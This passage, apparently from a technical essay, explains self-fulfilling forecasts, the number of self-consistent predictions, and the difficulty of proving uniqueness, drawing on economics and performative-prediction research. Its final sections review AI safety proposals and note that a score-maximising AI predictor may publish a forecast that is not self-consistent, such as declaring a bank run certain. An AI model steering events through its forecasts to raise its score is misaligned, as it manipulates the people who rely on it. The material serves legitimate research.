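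Forecasters often handle such reactions by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting the model to the latest data and publishing its new forecast. In this example, each election's turnout becomes the forecast for the next. If the first forecast is 30%, turnout is 16.8%, then 6.6%, 3.0% and 2.3%, before settling at 2.1%. If the first forecast is 70%, turnout settles at 97.9%. The forecasts end up accurate in both cases, although the electorate is the same.

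The existence proof shows that a correct public forecast exists, whether or not retraining would reach it. The forecast of 50%, for example, is correct the first time anyone publishes it, but corrections that start anywhere else move away from it. The philosopher Roger Buck argued in 1963 that a correct public forecast is possible if repeated corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood their theorem.

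Corrections can also fail when only one forecast is correct. Palacio-Vera contrasts "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, with "hermits", who do the opposite. If the electors are hermits, so that −8 becomes 8 in the formula, the curve slopes downward and crosses the diagonal only at 50%. But retraining from 30% gives 83%, then 7%, then 97%, and eventually alternates between about 2% and 98%. The number of self-consistent forecasts therefore doesn't determine whether retraining converges.

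*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data that follow a model's own deployment are enough to check whether it is stable under retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces give no reason to change it. But the check examines only one model at a time, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that there can be more than one stable model.

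Suppose a predictor has settled at 2.1% and tries every forecast up to 10%, and turnout never exceeds 3.9%. These results fit the S-shaped curve, which has two more self-consistent forecasts above 10%. They also fit a curve that is identical up to 10% but then stays flat at 3.9%, so that 2.1% is its only self-consistent forecast. More precise measurements in the same range would not help the predictor tell which curve it faces.

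### Why a slope above one implies at least two more

A steep slope gives some information about the rest of the curve. Suppose the reaction map is continuous, forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and the slope is above one at a self-consistent forecast *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Then at least two other forecasts are self-consistent.

The outcome minus the forecast is zero or positive at a forecast of 0. Just below *p* it is negative, because the outcome falls faster than the forecast as one moves left from *p*. The difference must therefore be zero at some forecast from 0 up to just below *p*, and that forecast is also self-consistent. The difference is positive just above *p* and zero or negative at a forecast of 1, so there is another self-consistent forecast somewhere from just above *p* up to 1.

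The forecast of 50% in the election is an example. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives another. An AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, and newspaper readers use the published figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula, a forecast of 60% is self-consistent, and the slope there is about 1.2. The argument implies at least one more self-consistent forecast on each side, and here these are 10% and 90%.

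The bounds are essential. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses reactions of the form

outcome = signal + β × forecast,

where the signal does not depend on the forecast, and neither forecasts nor outcomes have bounds. There is exactly one self-consistent forecast whenever β differs from one, even if β is very large. The tangent to the election curve at 50% has this form, with a signal of −0.5 and β equal to 2. It crosses the diagonal only at 50%, but it also gives a turnout of −10% when the forecast is 20%, and 110% when the forecast is 80%. If we cut the line off at 0 and 100%, both limits become self-consistent forecasts.

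Hardt also shows that with a linear reaction, the self-consistent forecast can be calculated from two rounds of retraining. In the election, the first two rounds from 30% lower the forecast by 13.2 and 10.2 points. If each later fall were the same fraction of the one before, the forecast would end at −29%. The method fails here because the reaction is a curve that has to flatten before turnout reaches zero.

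The lower bound on interest rates has a similar effect, but only below the target. In the inflation example, the forward map has a slope of 1.5 at the target and a floor at −2%, so it must meet the diagonal again at a second steady state below the target. The model has no upper bound on inflation, so the argument does not imply another steady state above the target.

A slope below one at a self-consistent forecast does not rule out other self-consistent forecasts. In the calibration by Benhabib and colleagues, the reaction map for inflation has a slope of 0.67 at the target, but the low-inflation steady state still exists. Ruling out others requires information about the reaction at other forecasts. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses bounds on the reactions at all possible forecasts to prove uniqueness for several predictors that influence one another.

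The slope can also change as people come to trust the predictor. Suppose each elector expects a turnout that is a weighted average of the forecast and 50%. If the forecast's weight is one half or less, the slope never exceeds one and only 50% is self-consistent. At a weight of 0.6, the slope at 50% is 1.2, and forecasts of 17% and 83% would also come true. A predictor could have a single self-consistent forecast while few people rely on it and gain others as its reputation improves.

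### Measuring the distance between forecasts of whole paths

A forecast of inflation for every future year is a path rather than a single number. The reaction map turns a forecast path into an actual path, and the self-consistent forecasts are the equilibrium paths. Whether an equilibrium path is isolated depends on how we measure the distance between paths.

In the running example, the gap between inflation and its 2% target grows by half each year. A path that starts 0.001 percentage points below the target is only 0.06 points below it after ten years, and about one point below after 17. Inflation reaches −2% in year 21 and stays there.

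One natural measure of the distance between two paths is the largest gap between them at any date. Every other equilibrium path that starts below the target is eventually at least four points away from it, and every path that starts above rises without limit. So no other equilibrium path stays within, say, three points of the target path, which makes it isolated. Local determinacy uses this measure, since it considers only paths that stay near the target forever.

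But someone who uses the forecast may care less about distant years. Suppose we give each year's gap 10% less weight than the previous year's, and define the distance as the largest weighted gap. The table compares the two measures.

| Gap in year 0 (points) | Year in which inflation reaches −2% | Largest gap (points) | Largest weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 1.49 |
| 0.001 | 21 | 4 | 0.44 |
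| 0.000001 | 38 | 4 | 0.073 |
| 0.000000001 | 55 | 4 | 0.012 |

Under the weighted measure, the target path is no longer isolated, because equilibrium paths that end at −2% can come arbitrarily close to it. The closer a path starts to the target, the later it falls to −2%. Since the gap between the two paths never exceeds four percentage points, its weighted size shrinks towards zero as the fall is delayed. This holds for any constant discount rate, however low.

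The paths that start above the target differ because their gaps grow without limit. With a 10% discount, the gap grows faster than its weight falls, so these paths are infinitely far from the target path. If the weight fell by at least a third each year, they too would come arbitrarily close to it.

The choice of measure also determines what a linear approximation around the target can show. When the largest gap is small, inflation stays near the target at every date, so the approximation is accurate. When only the weighted gap is small, inflation may be four points below the target in year 38. The floor matters that far from the target, but the approximation leaves it out.

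Neither measure is wrong, and an investor who needs a ten-year inflation forecast may reasonably ignore what happens in year 38. But a predictor's first ten forecasts can be almost identical on two paths that end at different inflation rates, so this investor cannot rely on an isolation result based on the largest gap to show that the long-run forecast is the only self-consistent one.

### How software arrives at a single answer

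Standard methods for computing an equilibrium usually stop after finding one, so the number of solutions the software returns shows how many equilibria exist only if the software searches for all of them.

Suppose a program forecasts inflation for 20 years. The forward map needs a value at one end, so the programmer might set inflation in year 20 to the 2% target. Working backwards, the program then computes inflation of 2% in every year. If the programmer sets year 20 to 1% instead, inflation in year 0 is 1.9997%. The two forecasts for year 0 are practically the same, and each run gives exactly one path because the programmer assumed a value for year 20.

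In larger models, the selection rule is usually the root count described in the first section. Okano explains that standard programs for linear models agree to within about one part in a hundred million because they all apply this rule using the same steps. Their agreement is good evidence that the programs contain no coding errors, but it is not independent evidence of uniqueness, since every program discards the same paths.

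Okano also describes OccBin, a method for models in which a constraint such as the lower bound binds only some of the time. It starts with a guess about the periods in which the bound binds, usually none. It solves the model under that guess, checks whether the resulting interest rates are consistent with the guess, and revises it if they are not. When the guess stops changing, the method returns the resulting path.

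In Holden's flexible-price example, two paths return to the target, and the initial guess can decide which one the procedure finds. If the guess is that the bound never binds, the procedure immediately stops at the path that stays at the target. If the guess is that the bound binds only in year 1, the procedure finds the path on which inflation first drops to −4%, and this guess is also consistent. Each run returns only one path and doesn't show that the other exists.

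*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) reports a similar result for games with so many players that each one responds only to how the whole population is distributed. One example has at least three equilibria, in which the population stays in state 1, 2 or 3. The same algorithm can reach different equilibria from different starting points.

The algorithm also affects which self-fulfilling forecast is reached. In the election example, retraining from a forecast of 40% leads to 2.1%. Newton's method, which follows the tangent at each step to where it meets the diagonal, starts from the same forecast and uses the same reaction map, but goes to 52.6% and then settles at 50%.

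For an AI predictor, the way its developers reward accuracy can also act as a selection rule. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a quadratic score, equal to twice the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it gave. This score rewards honesty when forecasts do not affect events. In the bank example, the expected score is 0.82 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%, and 0.52 for 60%. All three forecasts are honest, but the two that leave less uncertainty about the outcome score higher.

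The predictor can score even higher by publishing a forecast that is not self-consistent. By the formula in the example, announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6% and raises the expected score to 0.89, the highest possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that even when only one self-consistent forecast exists, a predictor that maximizes such a score may prefer another forecast. So when a single forecast maximizes the score, that forecast may not be self-consistent, and other forecasts may be.

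Researchers can reduce the risk of missing an equilibrium by running a program many times from different starting points. In the election example, retraining from random starting points would soon find both 2.1% and 97.9%, but it would miss 50% unless a run happened to start exactly there.

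## What a proof of a unique self-consistent forecast would need

To prove that only one forecast would come true, a predictor needs some information about the reaction to every forecast it could publish, but not the complete reaction map. A limit on the map's slope can be enough, and so can a few well-chosen tests.

### Reactions that shrink every difference

Suppose that the outcomes of any two different forecasts are closer together than the forecasts themselves, by at least some fixed percentage. Then at most one forecast is self-consistent, because the outcomes of two self-consistent forecasts would be exactly as far apart as the forecasts. Retraining also converges to this forecast from any starting point.

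Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they learn from. Farina and Perdomo (2026) explain in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that exactly one model is the best fit to the data it produces if ρ = εβ/γ < 1. Here ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model, β limits how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data, and γ is the least curvature of the loss. When the forecast is a single number scored by its squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the reaction map.

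The turnout example fails the condition because its S-shaped curve has a slope of 2 at 50%. A steep downward slope, however, is compatible with uniqueness, because a falling curve can cross the diagonal only once. For a forecast of a single number, a slope below one everywhere is therefore enough to ensure uniqueness.

One can prove uniqueness near an inflation target in the same way. In the calibration by Benhabib and colleagues, the flexible-price reaction map multiplies a small change in expected inflation by 4 divided by the nominal rate. If people expect inflation of at least 2.5%, the nominal rate is at least 4.3%, the multiplier is at most 0.93, and actual inflation is also at least 2.5%. The map therefore shrinks the largest gap between any two forecast paths that stay between 2.5% and, say, 10%, so the 4.2% target is the only equilibrium path in that range. The lower bound cannot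 be much below 2.5%, because the multiplier reaches one when people expect 2.2% inflation.

A slope limit just above one does not by itself prove that only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose turnout equals 99% of the forecast plus 1% of what the S-shaped curve gives. The same three forecasts are self-consistent, but the slope never exceeds 1.01. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012) shows that for any slope limit above one and any closed range of forecasts, there is a reaction map under which exactly the forecasts in that range come true. An analyst who estimates the steepest slope at 0.99, with an error of 0.02, therefore hasn't proved uniqueness, because the true slope could be as high as 1.01.

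### Adding up signs

The index theorem gives another way to prove uniqueness. Let *F* be the reaction map for a forecast made up of several numbers, and let *DF* be the matrix of its slopes, which gives the effect of each number in the forecast on each outcome. Suppose *F* is smooth and turns every forecast in a bounded convex set into an outcome in the same set. If det(*I* − *DF*) is not zero at any self-consistent forecast, then

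sum of the signs of det(*I* − *DF*) over all self-consistent forecasts = 1.

When the forecast is a single number, the determinant is one minus the slope, so its sign is positive where the slope is below one and negative where it is above one. In the turnout example, the signs are +1 at 2.1%, −1 at 50% and +1 at 97.9%, and they add up to 1.

Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, proves a version of this result by starting from a constant reaction, which gives the same outcome whatever the forecast. This reaction has one self-consistent forecast, with a positive sign. The proof then gradually blends in the actual reaction. Self-consistent forecasts can appear or vanish along the way, but the signs of those that do always cancel, so the sum of all the signs stays at 1. *A Rigorous Proof of the Index Theorem for Economists*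 (2022) concludes that the number of equilibrium prices in a market must be odd.

If every sign is positive, there can be only one self-consistent forecast. In *Nonlinear Mapping Convergence and Application to Social Networks*, Anderson and Ye (2017) use this to show that a smooth map has a single fixed point if retraining converges locally at every fixed point. They stress that their argument requires slopes only at the fixed points, whereas the shrinking argument requires them everywhere.

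The proof is difficult because it must cover every fixed point, including any that nobody has found. If only the 2.1% forecast has been found, the signs on the list already add up to 1, even though two more forecasts are missing. The proof therefore has to derive the signs from the equations without first finding the solutions.

This is possible for a more reluctant electorate, whose curve is centred on 80%:

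turnout = 1 / (1 + exp(−8 × (forecast − 0.8))).

The slope of this curve is 8 × turnout × (1 − turnout), so at a self-consistent forecast *P* it is 8*P*(1 − *P*), which is below one unless *P* lies between 14.6% and 85.4%. Throughout that range turnout is lower than the forecast, so no forecast there is self-consistent. The slope is therefore below one at every self-consistent forecast, so every sign is positive and exactly one forecast, 0.17%, comes true. The shrinking argument fails for this electorate because the slope is 2 at a forecast of 80%.

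*Equilibrium Stability and Uniqueness with a Large Number of Commodities* (2026) applies the method to whole markets. It shows that equilibrium prices are unique when there are enough goods and consumers are patient enough, because every equilibrium then has a positive sign.

In Evdokimov's bargaining model, a small change in the value of a deal can determine whether there is one equilibrium or several. Three players take turns at random to propose a deal, and any two of them can make one. A deal between players 2 and 3 is worth 1, but any deal that includes player 1 is worth only 0.4. Each round of delay reduces everyone's payoff by 10%. If players 2 and 3 each expect 0.43 from further bargaining, player 1 would have to offer a partner more than the deal is worth, and so passes. Both of them then still have a chance at a later deal, which justifies the 0.43. If they expect 0.35, player 1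 makes a deal with one of them and leaves the other with nothing, which justifies the 0.35. In a third equilibrium they expect 0.40, and player 1 is indifferent between making a deal and passing. By Evdokimov's results, there is only one equilibrium if deals with player 1 are worth anything between 0.43 and 1.

Conditions that guarantee uniqueness tend to be restrictive. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, describe an economy with two people who own equal amounts of two goods and have opposite tastes. Under logarithmic utility it has one equilibrium price, however strong those tastes are, but under quadratic utility it has three if the tastes are lopsided enough, for instance if each person gives one good nine times the weight of the other. Someone who observed trade only near one of these prices would struggle to tell which kind of utility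 people have.

The index theorem also fails if outcomes can leave the set of possible forecasts. In the inflation calibration, the sign is +1 at the target and −1 at the low-inflation steady state, so the signs sum to zero. Evans and Honkapohja add a floor under inflation, which restores the sum to 1 by either creating a third steady state with sign +1 or leaving only the target.

For whole paths, even the sum loses its meaning, because the running example has infinitely many equilibrium paths to add up.

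### Testing forecasts one at a time

A predictor can also rule out other forecasts by testing, if it knows how fast the reaction can change from one forecast to another. In the example of the reluctant electorate, suppose the predictor does not know the formula, only that each extra point of forecast raises turnout by between zero and two points. The gap between forecast and turnout can then change by at most one point for each point of forecast. If a test finds a gap of 39 points, no forecast less than 39 points away can be self-consistent.

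| Forecast tested (%) | Turnout (%) | Gap (points) | Forecasts ruled out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 31.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 to 100 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 0.8 to 39.2 |

Two tests rule out everything above 0.8%. Further tests would narrow the remaining range but never complete the proof, because the gap shrinks to zero near the self-consistent forecast and each test rules out less than the one before. Only local information can complete it. If the predictor also knows that the slope is below one between 0 and 0.8%, that range can contain only one self-consistent forecast.

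If only the direction of the reaction is known, the predictor can test for uniqueness by retraining repeatedly from forecasts of 0% and 100%. If turnout responds continuously and never falls when the forecast rises, the forecasts from 0% climb towards the lowest self-consistent forecast, and those from 100% fall towards the highest. In the reluctant electorate, the forecasts from 100% fall to 83%, 56%, 13% and 0.5%, and both sequences converge to 0.17%, which proves uniqueness. In the original electorate, they converge to different values, 2.1% and 97.9%.

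The number of tests needed grows quickly as a forecast includes more numbers. If each test cleared a range of 10 points, ten tests would cover one number, but covering two would take 100 and covering five would take 100,000. Even finding a single self-consistent forecast takes many tests. The next table applies formulas from *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) to the search for a forecast that is wrong by at most one point. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show only how the number of tests grows.

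| Numbers in the forecast | All tests chosen in advance | Second batch chosen after seeing the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 460 |
| 3 | 1 million | 32,000 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 220 million |

No algorithm that relies only on tests of the reaction can avoid this growth in the worst case. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) proves that for some fixed slope limit, the number of tests must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations* (2025) finds that in three or more dimensions, the exponential growth occurs even when the slope limit is only slightly above one.

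Proving uniqueness can be much harder than finding a solution. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (Dang, Qi and Ye, 2020) studies reactions that may jump but never fall when the forecast rises. If a forecast can take 1,000 values, about ten tests are enough to find one that comes true, because each test can halve the range. Proving that there is no other can take on the order of 1,000 tests. Every other forecast may miss its outcome by a single step, and changing one of those outcomes by one step would then create a second self-consistent forecast without affecting the other tests.

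Dang and colleagues show that when a forecast contains many numbers, deciding whether a known self-consistent forecast is the only one is co-NP-hard, even if a short program computes the reaction. A second self-consistent forecast is easy to check once found. But unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, there is in general no comparably short proof that no second one exists.

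### Fixing where a path ends

Economists usually simplify the problem for paths by choosing an end point and working backwards, as in the earlier examples of slumps that must end by a fixed date. In the models Holden studies, the P-matrix test shows exactly when this approach gives a single path.

In the previous section's 20-year inflation forecast, each end value that the programmer tried gave exactly one path. But an end value of exactly −2% fits many paths, because inflation that starts anywhere up to 1.9988% in year 0 reaches −2% by year 20.

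Fixing the end point does not always give a single path, and where it does, the choice of end point still needs justification, because people's expectations for year 20 depend on their expectations for year 21, and so on. A global proof would have to show that no other long-run forecast is self-consistent, which is the original problem.

### Stable models and stable mixtures

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a model that is stable under retraining is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly greater than one. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Another such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

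Their proof uses the same kind of blend as the electorate with a slope of 1.01. They mix the reaction from a hard fixed-point problem with a large share of the forecast itself. This keeps the fixed points and brings the slope close to one, but the search must then be more precise. The problem remains hard even with squared error and linear reactions, as long as the model's parameters are bounded. Without bounds, a linear reaction has exactly one self-consistent forecast unless its slope is one, as Hardt showed for a single number.

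The problem's difficulty depends on how far ρ exceeds one, relative to the error the predictor can accept. If the excess is tiny compared with that error, Anagnostides and colleagues have an efficient algorithm. If it is a small enough multiple of the error, the method in *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations* still works, but the computation it needs grows much faster as the acceptable error shrinks. At some larger multiple, any method that learns only by retraining needs, in the worst case, a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, though a particular application may be much easier.

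Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the predictor choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. In their example, a jump leaves no correct forecast, like the one in the previous section. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half, and 0 if it is higher. If the predictor retrains on only the latest outcome, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1. But if it fits each forecast to all past outcomes, the forecasts approach one half, and a random choice among them becomes almost stable.

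The general result follows from online learning, in which a program updates its model after every observation. Many such programs are guaranteed to eventually have an average loss almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among all the models used so far is then almost stable by definition. The reaction does not have to be continuous, but for the standard algorithms the loss must be convex. In a companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of models that a predictor must try in public to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required accuracy. They prove that little improvement is possible when the required accuracy is high.

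Stable mixtures are generally not unique. If two models are stable, any random choice between them is also stable, because the test compares average losses. In the turnout example, a predictor could choose randomly between publishing 2.1% and 97.9% in each election, with any probabilities. The forecast would be right every time, and no single forecast could have done better.

A stable mixture need not contain a correct forecast. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin before each election and publishes either 40% or 60%. Turnout is then 31% or 69%, so the forecast is always wrong by nine points. The mixture still passes the test, because the best single forecast for those turnouts, 50%, would have been wrong by 19 points.

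Farina and Perdomo show that when ρ is at most one, the average of the models in a mixture is itself stable if the mixture meets a slightly stricter condition. A ρ below one guarantees that there is only one stable model, and the average is then close to that model.

### Reactions to forecasts that nobody has published

All of these proofs need facts about forecasts far from the current one, which ordinary data do not contain. The predictor that tested every forecast up to 10% in the original electorate ended with a gap of 6.1 points between forecast and turnout. If turnout is also known never to rise by more than two points for each point of forecast, the predictor can rule out other self-consistent forecasts below 16.1%, but it cannot rule out those at 50% or 97.9%. The limit on the slope has to come from a source other than these tests.

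Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. Checking that a stable model also has the lowest loss of any model requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

Publishing more varied forecasts would help, but each experiment takes time and affects real events. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Some experiments are also too harmful to try. In the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a 90% chance of a bank run is a self-consistent forecast, so publishing it as an experiment would probably cause a run.

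Economists use a model's equations to derive the reaction to every forecast, including those nobody has made, so a proof can cover them all. The proof is only as reliable as the model is for forecasts far from past experience. The reaction to such forecasts may depend on promises that policymakers have never had to keep.

### What AI researchers propose

Some AI researchers have asked what a predictor should do when more than one forecast would come true if made. In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, the characters realise that training a company's general-purpose predictor for accuracy can favour forecasts that make themselves come true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, warns that a predictor that accounts for its own influence may have several self-consistent predictions available, and that accuracy alone does not favour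 one that is good for people.

Oesterheld and colleagues try to solve part of the problem by changing how forecasts are scored. Ordinary scores can reward a forecast that is not self-consistent, as in the bank example. For questions with two possible outcomes, they show that some scores make the highest-scoring forecast as accurate as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible in general for three or more outcomes. Even when such a score makes the forecast accurate, it does not rule out other accurate forecasts.

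*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) instead proposes removing the forecast's influence. A device sometimes erases the AI's answer before anyone reads it. The AI earns a reward only in those cases, so it has reason to predict what will happen if nobody sees its forecast. An unread forecast cannot change the outcome, so the reaction map is flat and has exactly one self-consistent forecast.

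But this forecast describes a world in which nobody has read it. Suppose electors in the turnout example expect 40% of people to vote when they see no forecast. Turnout is then 31%, which is the AI's answer. If people read the answer and believe it, turnout falls to 18%. The method therefore suits questions whose answers people can use without changing the event. It also assumes that no similar forecast reaches people. If another AI publishes a prediction while the first AI's is erased, the outcome depends on the published prediction, and there may again be several predictions that would come true if published.

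In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It would use Bayesian inference, which revises initial probabilities in light of data. The initial probabilities and the data together determine one probability for each well-defined question. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a safety advantage because it leaves the system no freedom to pick an answer that serves some other purpose.

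More than one public forecast can be self-consistent even when this kind of uniqueness holds. In the turnout example, the question "What will turnout be if the published forecast is 2.1%?" has one correct answer, 2.1%, and the same question about a forecast of 97.9% also has one correct answer, 97.9%. Correct answers to every such question would give the whole reaction map, but someone would still have to decide which forecast to publish.
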